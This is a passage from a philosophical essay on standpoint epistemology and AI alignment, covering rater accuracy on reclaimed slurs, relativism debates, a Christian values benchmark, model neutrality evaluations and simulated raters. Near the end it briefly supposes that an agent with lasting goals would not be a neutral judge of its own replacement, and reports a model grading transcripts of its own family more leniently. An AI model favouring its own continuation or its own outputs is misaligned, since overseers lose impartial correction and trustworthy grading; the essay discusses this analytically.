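The measure here should be d′ rather than the number of harmful messages that raters catch. Suppose that before the meetings raters catch 70% of the messages that demeaned someone and wrongly flag 20% of the others, and that afterwards they catch 85% and wrongly flag 35%. Their d′ has risen only from 1.37 to 1.42, which means the meetings have made them more willing to call a message demeaning but hardly any better at telling which messages were.

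The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two sets of raters, the researchers would need about 175 raters in each. To have the same chance of detecting whether the meetings helped gay raters more than straight raters by 0.3 standard deviations, they would need about 350 in each of four sets, or 1,400 in all. That is more than the 828 people who rated posts for ModelCitizens, but a large AI company could recruit that many.

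The recipients' records wouldn't be perfect, since people sometimes hide their feelings or change their minds. But they would let us score raters without assuming that gay raters are right. A gay rater who enjoys the word could easily misjudge a recipient who hates it, and would lose points for that mistake.

The researchers could also ask raters how often a filter deletes gay users' messages and check the answers against the platform's logs. Gay raters might have no advantage on a statistical question like that, even if they were much better at reading the messages.

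## Whether standpoint theory collapses into relativism

The proposed reclaimed-slur experiment would score raters against recipients' reports of their own feelings. A critic could ask from what standpoint the researchers chose those reports as the right standard. If they say the choice is obvious to anyone, they seem to claim the view from nowhere that standpoint theorists reject. If they say it looks right from where they stand, someone who stands elsewhere can pick a different standard.

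### The bias paradox

The philosopher Louise Antony named this problem the "bias paradox" in 1993. Feminist critics of science had attacked particular studies as biased. Many of them also held that bias is unavoidable and sometimes useful, and that the ideal of impartiality is itself biased, because in practice it hides the prejudices that everyone shares. Antony asked how anyone could object to the bias in that ideal without relying on the ideal.

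Kristina Rolin pressed the point against standpoint theory in 2006. Engqvist (2020), in *The Bias Paradox*, reconstructs the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. All knowledge depends on the knower's social position.
2. Some positions give a less partial and less distorted view than others.
3. To know which positions are better, someone would have to compare them from a position with no stake in the answer.
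4. If all knowledge depends on social position, there is no such position.
5. So nobody can know that some positions are better than others.

A standpoint theorist apparently has to either admit that neutral ground exists or stop ranking positions. Engqvist notes that the conclusion isn't strictly a contradiction, since some positions could be better without anyone knowing it. That possibility wouldn't help much if a developer had to choose raters.

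Engqvist borrows a distinction from Natalie Ashton and Robin McKenna between two ways knowledge might depend on social position. The dependence might be causal, because people's positions affect what they come across and bother to look into. Or it might be constitutive, so that what counts as evidence for one person isn't evidence for another. The causal claim is much easier to believe, but it gives the third step little support. For example, someone who grew up beside a river may be the first to know that it floods, but a visitor can also learn this from the watermarks on the houses.

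### The stick in the pond

The political theorist Susan Hekman gave a well-known version of the relativism charge in 1997. Harding had described feminist accounts as "less false" and less partial than the ones they replaced. Hekman objected that such comparisons require "a shared discourse—a metanarrative, even", an overarching story whose standards apply to everybody. Yet Harding's criticism of science rested on denying that any such story exists.

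In a reply published the same year, Harding recalled a lesson from elementary school. A stick in a pond looks bent, but from another spot on the bank it looks straight, as it really is, and optics explains the difference. Michaelian (2008), in *Privileged Standpoints/Reliable Processes*, thinks this was a better answer than Harding realized. It suggests that people can compare two positions by using both, along with a theory of why one misleads. They also don't need a metanarrative, because they can act on a belief and see whether the action succeeds, as when someone reaches for the stick where it appears to be and misses it.

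But Harding drew a weaker lesson, that different social locations tend to produce different accounts. She later gave up the comparison to looking at a stick because it suggested that there was one best place to stand. Michaelian answers that there can be several good places to look from.

The harder problem with the comparison is that everyone around the pond agrees they can check whether the stick is bent by pulling it out. There is no equivalent check for labor markets, and people who disagree about them often also disagree about what would settle the question.

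Harding's more general defense separates two kinds of relativism. Sociological relativism is the view that people's beliefs and standards vary with their society and their place in it. Judgmental relativism is the view that none of these beliefs or standards is better than any other. Harding accepts the first, as she must if she wants researchers to look for the social causes of their own beliefs, but rejects the second.

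This distinction is sound. Astronomers' beliefs have social causes, but the planets move in ellipses whatever astronomers believe. However, the distinction only clarifies which view Harding holds, and Hekman asked how she could justify it. Harding made that harder to answer by writing that researchers can sort beliefs into more and less false without claiming that any are true. Part of her reason was that scientific claims must stay open to revision. Michaelian replies that holding a claim tentatively means tentatively holding that it is true. He argues that without truth, we could rank claims only by something like how well they serve people's interests, which differ between groups. It is hard to see what "less false" could mean if not "closer to the truth", so a defender of Harding should probably drop this part of her view.

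### Local standards and trained perception

Rolin's own solution in 2006 was to do without a neutral standard. On her "default and challenge" model, as Engqvist describes it, people may rely on a belief until someone challenges it, and must then defend it or change it. The researchers in the slur experiment could therefore start by trusting recipients' reports. If a critic showed that people often hide hurt feelings from researchers, the researchers would have to respond, perhaps by checking what recipients had told their friends. But they would not have to justify the standard to someone who assumed nothing. Rolin argues that this isn't "anything goes", because the framework has to answer criticism from outside it.

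Engqvist objects that justification then depends on which challenges happen to come up, and so may become disconnected from reality. If everyone in a community shared a false belief, which was Harding's main worry, no one would challenge it. Rolin's model explains how people with different starting points can argue productively, but it also needs a rule that someone should seek out challengers. Harding's advice to start from the lives of people whom an assumption doesn't fit would supply that rule.

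Quill Kukla questions a different assumption, generally held by philosophers, that if some evidence justifies one person's belief, it would justify the same belief for any rational person who received the same inputs. In *Objectivity and perspective in empirical knowledge*, Kukla (2006) argues that claims can be objective even when this is false. The argument draws on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that people need learned concepts to perceive something as a thing of a certain kind. For instance, a birdwatcher hears a chiffchaff where another walker hears only chirping. Both hear the same sound and the walker isn't being irrational, but only the birdwatcher is justified in believing that a chiffchaff is singing. Which bird is singing is still an objective matter. A gay user who hears affection in the greeting may likewise be perceiving something that is there.

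If Kukla is right, a ranking of positions can be justified even if some rational people can't see why, which removes one reason to demand a judge with no position. But training can also teach people to perceive things that don't exist. Phrenologists learned from one another to feel a person's character in the bumps of the skull, and presumably they felt like experts. Kukla (2008) describes objectivity as "epistemic accountability to the real" and credits standpoint theorists with treating the choice of standpoint as at least partly an empirical question. An outsider needs some empirical check to tell the birdwatcher's expertise from the phrenologist's error. The walker, for example, can record the song and compare it with a labeled recording.

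### Standpoints as reliable methods

Michaelian combines standpoint theory with reliabilism, the view that knowledge is, roughly, true belief that comes from a reliable process. In 1994, the philosopher Philip Kitcher had suggested that standpoint theorists should ask which positions give people access to reliable ways of forming beliefs. Michaelian adjusts this suggestion because Harding says outsiders can use a standpoint too. He treats a standpoint as a method of inquiry in which the lives of a particular group set the questions and priorities. On his account, a standpoint is privileged if this method leads to true beliefs more often than rival methods do.

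This also answers Antony's question, much as she did herself. She proposed that a bias is good when it leads people toward the truth and bad when it leads them away, and that only research can show which biases are which. Some biases are indispensable. On Noam Chomsky's theory of language, for example, children can learn grammar only because they are born inclined to consider some grammars and not others. People can therefore criticize bad biases without claiming to be unbiased themselves.

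Engqvist's own solution is similar. In one example, a company asks its staff whether skin color affects anyone's chance of becoming chief executive. Magnus, a white manager from a rich family, says no, because he knows his colleagues and is sure they would treat everyone fairly. Henry, a person of color who cleans the floors, says yes, because he knows how many people like him never get a proper education. Each answer fits what the man already believes, which Engqvist calls subjective justification. Objective justification requires grounds that make a belief likely to be true, and only Henry has them. Engqvist can therefore say that all knowledge is situated in the subjective sense while some positions are better in the objective sense.

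That removes the contradiction, but Engqvist simply tells us that Henry is right. He also assumes, without argument, that there is a reality independent of what anyone thinks. The assumption is reasonable, but a real company would still have to find out whether Henry was right, for instance by examining its promotion records and the schooling it requires.

Like the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michaelian says claims of privilege should be specific, and he complains that even the term "the marginalized" is often unclear. He keeps one of Harding's more political ideas, that knowledge is more valuable when it is useful to marginalized people. But on his account usefulness adds value only to true beliefs, so a method that produced useful falsehoods would get no credit.

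### Relativism without equality

In *Scientific Perspectives, Feminist Standpoints, and Non-Silly Relativism*, Ashton (2020) thinks standpoint theorists should stop resisting the label "relativist". Ashton defines relativism by three claims: a belief is justified only relative to some system of standards, there is or could be more than one such system, and there is no neutral way to rank them. If justification depends on a social perspective, then the justification for any ranking of perspectives does too, which makes standpoint theory relativist.

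Ashton's relativist can say that some systems are much worse than others, judged by the standards of her own system. She doesn't have to say that all systems are equally good, which would itself be a ranking, and apparently one made from a neutral position. Critics may complain that her ranking is "merely" relative. Ashton asks what better kind of justification they have in mind, since on the relativist's view there isn't one.

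The position is consistent, but it is hard to see what it offers someone who isn't already persuaded. Cormick (2022) illustrates this problem in *Can Standpoint Epistemology Avoid Inconsistency, Circularity, and Unnecessariness?* by examining the Marxist sociologist Michael Löwy.

Löwy held that social scientists can't settle their disagreements neutrally, because each has a class point of view. To avoid relativism, he argued that the workers' point of view is more reliable, since workers need the truth in order to free themselves while the bourgeoisie benefits from illusions. Cormick asks why this argument should depend any less on a class point of view than the disagreements it is supposed to settle. It also assumes that workers are oppressed, which is one of the things in dispute. A conservative might reply that workers benefit from private property because it increases what society produces.

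One way to repair Löwy's theory is to admit, as Ashton recommends, that the tie-breaker also belongs to a standpoint. But then the workers' standpoint is best as judged from the workers' standpoint, which gives nobody outside it a reason to adopt it. The opposite repair is to allow that people can establish the facts about capitalism neutrally. But as the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh pointed out, if Marx already knew enough about capitalism to tell that workers saw it most clearly, he didn't need their point of view to learn about it.

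Cormick avoids both problems by using standpoints only as guides to future research. We can test a clock when we know the time from another source, then rely on it when we don't. Similarly, people can look at past inquiries whose results they accept on independent grounds, see which standpoints helped, and use those standpoints to investigate open questions. This isn't circular, because the evidence for a standpoint doesn't depend on that standpoint, and the standpoint is still needed because the new questions haven't been answered.

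Cormick illustrates this with mock-jury experiments by the psychologist Samuel Sommers, which the philosopher José Medina has discussed. Half the juries were all white and half were racially mixed. The mixed juries raised concerns about racism more often, and their white members were more likely than their Black members to raise them. This fits Michaelian's idea that outsiders can use a standpoint. But these concerns, like the ratings of possible racism in Nelson's study, could not be scored against known correct answers. A better test would count mistakes about the evidence, which anyone could check against the trial record.

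Cormick admits that this approach takes some knowledge for granted, in this case that racism exists, and so may look less critical than Löwy's. But people who take nothing for granted can't give anyone a reason to adopt any standpoint. Ashton might answer that this knowledge also belongs to a perspective, though a very widely shared one. Even if so, this makes little practical difference as long as both sides of a dispute share that perspective.

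### A Christian benchmark

A recent benchmark shows how these answers apply to AI. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, put 807 questions to 20 models from 2025 and earlier. The questions covered seven parts of life, including health, money, relationships and faith. Most were open-ended, and language models graded those answers by two standards, a pluralistic account of a good life and a Christian account anchored in the Nicene Creed, which Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant churches share. The benchmark left out topics on which Christians widely disagree, such as church government.

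The average score was 78 by the pluralistic standard and 61 by the Christian one. The gap was largest for faith, at 79 and 48, and smallest for health, at 80 and 75. In one example, someone asked how to forgive a close friend. A typical answer recommended forgiveness as a way to heal, and it scored low on the Christian standard because it didn't treat forgiveness as an obligation. An answer that cited Scripture and suggested prayer scored high.

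Skytland and colleagues are more open about their standard than most benchmark designers, and they call it an "evaluative lens." They ask readers to treat the scores as comparisons that show how closely answers fit the lens, not whether the answers are correct. They add that the pluralistic standard is also a lens.

The average drop isn't surprising, since a rubric that rewards Christian reasoning will mark down answers written for people of every religion. A Buddhist rubric would presumably do the same. The change in the models' ranking is more informative. Two versions of xAI's Grok tied for first by the pluralistic standard, with 85, but tied for eighth by the Christian one, with 63. Alibaba's Qwen3 came first by the Christian standard, with 70.

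Skytland and colleagues sometimes make stronger claims. They write that models' usual answers replace an orientation toward God with "a fragmented secular worldview", and in discussing the theological implications they say that models need moral anchoring in Scripture. Accepting the scores as comparisons is not by itself a reason to accept either claim.

### What an outsider could accept

Suppose a group of gay users publishes a benchmark for toxicity filters and is just as open about its perspective. A standpoint theorist would want platforms to do more than acknowledge that perspective. But a Christian developer could ask why it deserves more than acknowledgment if the Christian one doesn't.

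Gay people are the obvious marginalized group, but Christians are a persecuted minority in some countries and a powerful majority in others, and Skytland and colleagues believe that the way companies train models discourages explicitly theological claims. If a platform has to decide who is marginalized before it knows whose account to trust, it returns to Löwy's tie-breaker. In a handbook chapter in *Philosophy of Science*, Rolin reports a related worry about Longino's open scientific communities, which is that outnumbered scientists with racist or sexist views could demand a hearing as a neglected minority. So marginalization is a good reason to look at what a group has noticed, but it can't be the reason to believe that the group is right.

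A track record is a better reason to trust the benchmark. Suppose the platform takes 100 deletions that the gay users' benchmark identifies as mistakes and 100 that its usual audit identifies as mistakes, and asks the recipients whether each message demeaned them. Recipients say that 80 of the messages picked by the benchmark did not, compared with 50 of those picked by the audit. A straight engineer with no interest in gay politics could accept this result and use the benchmark to decide which deletions to review next month. She would only need to agree with its makers that recipients usually know how they felt.

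The Christian perspective could earn trust in the same way. Skytland and colleagues suspect that repeated secular advice gradually changes how people think about virtue and purpose, but they measured chatbots' answers, not the effect on users. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to different chatbots for a year. If the results showed that Christians had noticed a real effect that others missed, an atheist would have some reason to take their next warning seriously.

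The defensible form of standpoint theory for factual questions is therefore fairly modest. It holds that, on a specified subject, inquiry that starts from a particular group's lives finds more truths or makes fewer mistakes than a specified alternative. People can test this claim without sharing the standpoint, and it may be true of some groups and subjects and false of others. The claim is compatible with the idea that everyone's beliefs have social causes, but not with the stronger idea that people can judge evidence only by their own group's standards.

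### Questions of value

No such test could show whether forgiveness is a duty, or how much a bystander's discomfort with a slur should count. Some feminist philosophers think values can be tested against experience, however. Rolin describes Elizabeth Anderson's argument that emotional experiences can be evidence for value judgments. Someone who takes revenge and feels only shame, for example, has a reason to think less of revenge. But a Christian may find peace in obeying God, while someone who has left the church may feel relief at having stopped, and each can cite those feelings as evidence.

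Rolin also reports a caution from the philosopher Miriam Solomon. Testing values by what they contribute to science shows researchers whether the values are fruitful, but not whether they are morally right, because bad values sometimes lead to good science and good values to bad science.

A standpoint theorist who claims an advantage on questions of value has to assume that there are moral truths that don't depend on the judge's standpoint. Otherwise there is nothing for a standpoint to be reliable about. She also has to show that starting from marginalized lives makes people more likely to find those truths. Starting there helps them find out what happens to people, but it doesn't follow that it helps them find moral truths.

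Cormick's method might help if we begin with moral judgments that both sides already accept. Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, and enslaved people surely saw this sooner than most of their owners. This gives them a track record of sorts, which an outsider can recognize. But it is only one case, and we chose it because we know how it turned out. A fair record would also include marginalized people's moral mistakes, such as some abused wives' belief that a husband's violence is natural. Christians could also claim some credit, since many abolitionists argued from Scripture, although many slaveholders did too.

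Someone who doesn't believe in moral truth can still argue for the gay users' benchmark by appealing to values the listener already holds. If the engineer thinks that humiliating people is bad, evidence that the filter humiliates gay users should persuade her. If she doesn't care, Ashton's relativist can say the engineer is wrong by the relativist's own standards, but that gives the engineer no reason to change her mind.

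## Whether a language model can judge from no position or from every position

Language models graded the open-ended answers in the Christian benchmark, and they do the ranking in constitutional AI. A platform could also ask a model whether to delete the greeting between friends. The model would have no sexuality, no friends and no account to lose, so it might seem to judge from no position. It might instead seem to judge from every position, because developers train models on text by and about a vast range of people.

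### The view from everywhere

The second idea came from a study of politics, *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When asked to rank five moral values, every model put care first and fairness second, ahead of loyalty, authority and purity, which conservatives tend to stress more than liberals do. On twelve scales of political opinion, the models' answers were on average 13% more liberal than their own estimates of a typical American's answers, and only Gemini showed no measurable lean.

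The researchers suggested that this lean might be a kind of impartiality. A model has no class or race, so by default it tends to look for the best outcome for everyone concerned, which may be what Rawls had in mind. But they also listed simpler explanations, such as the training text and the raters' guidelines, and called the training data unrepresentative.

Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that a language model's judgments might be impartial because they draw on everyone's perspective, not because they exclude it. Rawls's critics doubted that people can set aside who they are, and objected that the veil of ignorance hides experience that a fair choice requires. According to Neuman, a model has no identity to set aside, and its parameters encode descriptions of very many lives. Its judgments would therefore come close to meeting Okin's demand that the chooser think as everybody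 in turn.

The political philosopher Ryan Muldoon had already used "view from everywhere" differently. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* explains that in his version, political decisions come from combining citizens' own perspectives through bargaining. His citizens can object if someone gets their perspective wrong, whereas Neuman's model relies on what people happen to have written.

Neuman doesn't claim that today's models reason as Rawls recommends. A model that recommends redistribution might be protecting the worst-off, maximizing welfare or repeating phrases that its developers rewarded, and its answer could read the same in each case. In the abstract, Neuman promises data comparing people with models before and after tuning, but the paper only proposes a test and reports no results from it.

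In the proposed test, researchers would give a model the same policy choice with no assigned identity, with an identity such as employer or worker, and behind a veil of ignorance, where it doesn't know which group it will belong to. The groups would have invented names, such as Orins and Belans, so that the model couldn't rely on familiar political arguments. Researchers would also vary the odds of ending up in each group.

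The odds of belonging to each group can change which policy offers more expected welfare. Suppose there are 90 Orins and 10 Belans. One policy gives each Orin 10 units of welfare and each Belan 2, and another gives them 8 and 6. Someone equally likely to belong to either group expects 6 units from the first policy and 7 from the second. Someone equally likely to be any of the 100 people expects 9.2 and 7.8. A model that chose the second policy in both cases would be acting as Rawls's rule requires, and one that chose the policy with the higher expected welfare in each case would be acting on Harsanyi's. If a model's choice changed only when researchers renamed the Belans "Black" or "white", it would be responding to the label.

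The training data remain the weak point, as Neuman acknowledges. Affluent and educated people write and preserve more text, English dominates, and outsiders wrote some of the text about marginalized groups. Developers could add first-person testimony and neglected moral traditions. They would then have to decide whether to weight voices by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, and whether hateful views should count at all. Building the view from everywhere therefore requires developers to decide whose judgments count, and Neuman concedes that this choice has no neutral answer.

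### What models choose

In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, a small survey from 2025, Dong, Ma and colleagues asked four open models to choose among four societies from behind a veil of ignorance. They told each model that chance would place it in the high-income or the low-income group.

| Society | High income | Low income | Average | Value to someone for whom each doubling of income is worth the same |
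|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 | $31,600 |
| B | $60,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $42,400 |
| C | $50,000 | $35,000 | $42,500 | $41,800 |
| D | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The last two columns, which are not from the survey, assume an equal chance of each income. All four models avoided A. The model phi4 consistently chose D, as maximin requires, while gemma3 and qwen3 favored B or C. The last column shows that B is the best choice for one of Harsanyi's choosers if each doubling of income is worth the same. Both patterns are therefore consistent with impartiality, so a person who consulted an impartial model would get an answer that depended on which model they used.

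A second survey added different chances of moving from the low-income group to the high-income one. Phi4 picked society D with high mobility in all 100 trials, although everyone in D earns the same and moving up changes nothing. The choice was harmless, but it suggests that an attractive phrase can influence a model even when the phrase makes no difference to the outcome. Wording also mattered to the people in the harvesting game, where the veil had no significant effect once the principles had neutral names.

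Dong and colleagues haven't yet compared the models with people. Researchers also can't assume that a model will apply Rawls's theory competently. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Bialy asked seven models to apply it to a story about sentient geometric shapes. One gave a sophisticated answer, but others gave confused or generic ones.

Models from different companies also differ. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behavior, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's poor year. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models generally rated disloyalty as less serious, and cruelty and unfairness as more serious. The gap grew as companies' models became more capable.

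A model's ratings can differ from American opinion and still reflect a view from everywhere, since most people aren't American. But models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, which is harder to reconcile with that view. If models were approaching a view that drew on all of humanity, it shouldn't matter so much who built them. Kirgis couldn't tell which stage of training caused the differences, and newer models may show a different pattern.

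A model may also lose the disagreement among people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Takemoto of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Larger models' overall preferences closely matched people's, but the models gave almost the same answer every time on dilemmas that divided people. If 80% of people would call the greeting toxic, a judge like this would call it toxic nearly every time, reproducing the majority vote and losing the two gay raters' dissent.

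### A position built up in layers

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, reply to Neuman that every model has a particular position. Even if the world's texts did represent every position, a developer samples and filters them, hires particular raters and writes particular rules, and the result is what the paper calls "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address".

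Murray-Rust and colleagues object to the word "bias" because it means deviation from a standard, and people who use it often don't say which standard. They cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, of which 82% gave no working definition. When a platform requires real names, for example, critics can ask whether it enforces the rule in a biased way, but that question leaves out who decides what counts as a real name and whether the platform needs the rule at all. Murray-Rust and colleagues would say that the platform has taken a position on names, which it should state and defend.

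A model's position builds up in stages, starting with the training text. The filter meant to remove harmful content from C4, a large collection of web text, also removed African American English and LGBTQ text. A model trained on what remained would have fewer chances to learn how gay friends use a reclaimed slur. Raters and written principles then shape which responses the model is likely to give. A company that builds a product on the model adds hidden instructions, and the user's messages shift the answers further. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the context explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political quiz.

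They also distinguish three things that people often confuse when they talk about a model's values. The greeting shows how the three can differ.

| | What it is | Where to look for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' position | The outlook of the people who choose data, rate outputs and write rules | Facts about raters, and statements by raters and developers about themselves | Most of the raters know the word only as an insult |
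| Intended position | How the makers want the model to behave | Constitutions, specifications and hidden instructions | A written rule permits friendly uses of reclaimed words |
| Enacted position | What the model's outputs actually do | Audits, usually by outsiders | The model still labels the greeting toxic |

Someone who read only the written rule would think the gay raters' view had prevailed. According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, public information about makers is mostly about people with little power, such as annotators, while companies describe themselves with general statements about values. Harding's strong objectivity would require focusing instead on the people who write the rules, because they have more influence than any one rater.

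This account describes models better than "nowhere" or "everywhere" does, but it leaves two problems. First, "bias" is still the right word when there is an agreed standard, as Murray-Rust and colleagues accept for areas such as discrimination law. If recipients' reports show that a filter wrongly flags friendly messages from gay users more often than those from others, the filter is biased under that standard. Second, stating a position doesn't show that it is a good one, since a developer could document every layer of a model that was wrong about the greeting.

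Neuman and Murray-Rust's team disagree less than their slogans suggest. A model's parameters may well encode many perspectives, but its default answer will still give some of them more weight than others.

### How developers test for neutrality

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that true political neutrality is impossible for AI, but that developers can approximate it. The largest developers try to measure something like neutrality, but their standards differ.

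OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
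- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI measured political bias against the Model Spec, its own rules for how its models should behave. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Answers departed from the standard more in response to charged liberal questions than to charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in the ones that are. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI acknowledged its framework reflected internal definitions and was designed mainly for English and the United States.

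Anthropic measures political even-handedness by symmetry, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides. A Claude model grades whether the two answers in each pair have similar depth and quality. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3% of pairs, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came mainly from requests for persuasive arguments and for funny stories with a political message. Separate scores measure how often the model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

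The test's history illustrates the point about makers' positions. Anthropic released the test in November 2025, when the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the company acknowledged that there was no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

Both standards are reasonable for a chatbot that discusses politics with the public, but they measure how a model talks about disputes, not how it settles them. A model asked for one essay in favor of allowing reclaimed slurs and one against could write two equally good essays and earn full marks for even-handedness. The same model could then label every greeting that uses a reclaimed slur toxic when a platform used it as a filter. Symmetry also requires someone to choose the two sides, and gay users' disagreement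 about the word doesn't follow party lines.

### Models that play members of a group

If a model's default answer gives too little weight to gay users, a developer might tell it to answer as a gay user. A developer can also cheaply produce thousands of simulated raters with any mixture of identities.

Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson warned in 2025 that models used in place of human participants can misportray identity groups and understate the differences within them. A model is likely to misportray a group when outsiders wrote much of the text about that group. For example, a model simulating a gay user may give the answers that straight people imagine a gay person would give.

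Flattening means losing the differences within a group. Suppose that 55% of gay users would keep the greeting and 45% would delete it. A model that always gives the more common answer would produce 100 simulated gay raters who all want to keep it, and the platform would wrongly conclude that gay users agree. Using more simulated raters wouldn't help, because they all come from the same model and share its errors.

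Neuman distinguishes three levels at which a simulation of a group might succeed. At the first, a model only uses the group's typical words. At the second, it matches the group's average survey answers. At the third and most demanding level, it would reproduce how members weigh conflicting interests, what they disagree about and how their answers change when a question is reworded. Neuman thinks only a simulation at the third level should be taken seriously as moral reasoning from a social position.

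Existing studies mostly concern the first two levels. Neuman cites a 2023 study in which models told to be liberal or conservative justified their answers with the moral values typical of each side. Another 2023 study found that models' opinions resembled those of some demographic groups more than others. The levels also interfere with each other, since Murray-Rust and colleagues cite work in which a model's own position persisted while it played an assigned role.

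Neuman proposes testing for the third level by giving the same dilemmas to real people and to models assigned matching identities, then comparing the spread of answers and the reasons for them as well as the averages. People whose identities suggest conflicting answers, such as religious progressives, would be especially informative. In the greeting example, a developer could recruit gay Christians who dislike the word and see whether the model predicted their answers or relied on a single idea of "the gay user".

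Even a simulation that failed this test could be useful early on. A model playing a dozen kinds of user might produce objections that the platform's staff hadn't considered, and the staff could then ask real users about them.

### No stake and no life

Rawls required parties who have a large stake in the outcome but don't know which position will be theirs. A model with nothing to gain is more like a disinterested spectator. It has no selfish reason to favor the bystander over the sender, which is an advantage over most human judges. But the able-bodied people in Oregon who misjudged life in a wheelchair weren't misled by selfishness, and a disinterested model could repeat their mistake if it had learned from text like theirs.

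Models may also come to have something like a stake. Neuman points out that an ordinary chatbot holds no office and owns no property, but that an agent with lasting memory, long-term goals and a role in an organization could become an interested party. Continued operation would help such an agent reach its goals, whether or not it felt anything, so it would not be a neutral judge of whether to replace it.

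Language models can show a slight partiality when grading. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1 score transcripts of unacceptable behavior, sometimes telling it that Claude had produced them and sometimes that another company's model had. It scored the same transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told they came from Claude. This doesn't show that the model has interests, but companies often use their own models to grade their own products, and the companies certainly have a stake in the results.

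Testing a model's impartiality is therefore safer than inferring it from the kind of system the model is. One test is to change the identities in a case and see whether the verdict changes. Neuman adds that a fair judge should ignore labels while responding to real differences in circumstances. For a reclaimed slur, the speaker's identity is a real difference, since a gay friend and a hostile stranger can type the same word for different purposes. A good judge should change its verdict if the speaker is the stranger instead of the friend, but not if only the friend's race changes.

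In classic standpoint theory, a model can't achieve a standpoint because it has no social location to reflect on. But many standpoint theorists think outsiders can achieve one by degrees, and a model's training text includes more testimony and theory than any person could read. Tilton's warning about well-meaning readers also applies to models, because more of the same text won't correct a distorted picture.

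For factual questions, a developer doesn't need to settle whether a model can have a standpoint. In the proposed experiment on reclaimed slurs, the developer could compare the model's predictions of who felt demeaned with those of gay raters. Whichever predicted more accurately would be the better judge of that question, regardless of how broadly the model was trained.

Strong objectivity also requires inquirers to examine their own position, but a model's account of its own position is poor evidence. Neuman and colleagues asked their seven models how much tuning had shifted their political answers, and the estimates averaged 11% in the liberal direction. The researchers then compared a small Llama model before and after tuning and also found an average shift of 11%, which seemed to confirm the estimates.

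The match is probably a coincidence. The researchers note that models contain no record of what each stage of training did. The Llama figure comes from one small model and depends heavily on a single scale. Before tuning, the model strongly agreed with every statement on a scale of sexism, and afterward it rejected them all, a shift of 95% of the scale's range. The average shift across the other eleven scales is about 3%. People therefore have to do most of the examining, by documenting the data and the raters and auditing what the model does.

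Some experiences may never reach the model. Before women named sexual harassment, few had written about their experiences as instances of one thing. A capable model might have found the pattern in a thousand candid resignation letters, but someone would first have had to believe there was a pattern to look for and persuade the women to write the letters. A platform's filter can create the same kind of gap if it deletes friendly uses of a slur before anyone collects the site's text, because the next model will have fewer examples of such uses to learn from.

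## Whether knowing more about harm gives authority over alignment targets

Suppose researchers run the proposed experiment on reclaimed slurs, and gay raters predict recipients' feelings more accurately than straight raters or any language model. A platform would then have good reason to ask gay raters which messages demean people, but not yet to let them decide which messages to delete, because that decision also binds people who disagree with them.

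### Being right and being in charge

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that knowing more gives someone authority over others. Even if some people do judge political questions better than others, he still asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more than their patients, for example, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

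Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund holds that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. People who think their own race should rule the others don't qualify, so their objections carry no weight. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope knew God's will, atheists could reasonably object to laws that rested on Catholic doctrine. Similarly, if a platform consulted gay users, a bystander could reasonably doubt that those users know best, even if they do.

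In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund applied this to the idea that economists should have more votes. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us".

That objection would be strong if Estlund thought numbers were enough to give a decision authority. But he thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because the process does better than chance, in a way that all qualified people can recognize. Tossing a coin would also treat everyone equally, but nobody wants to make laws that way. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer shouldn't free a prisoner whom a jury has wrongly convicted, partly because trials tend to convict the guilty. If verdicts were random, jailers would have little reason to respect them.

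Standpoint theorists can build on this part of the argument. If most voters misjudge reclaimed slurs, a majority vote about them may do worse than a coin toss. Estlund judges whole procedures, so failure on one subject wouldn't discredit all of a platform's votes. But if the platform knows that its votes on this subject go wrong and that consulting gay users would help, the people who keep losing those votes have little reason to accept the results. Gay users' knowledge doesn't give them authority over the decision, but ignoring it weakens the authority of whoever decides.

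*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's reply doesn't block every argument for rule by the knowledgeable. But according to *Authority and Expertise*, obeying an expert makes sense when it corrects for one's own unreliability, provided that it doesn't reintroduce a similar problem. The difficulty of identifying reliable raters is one such problem.

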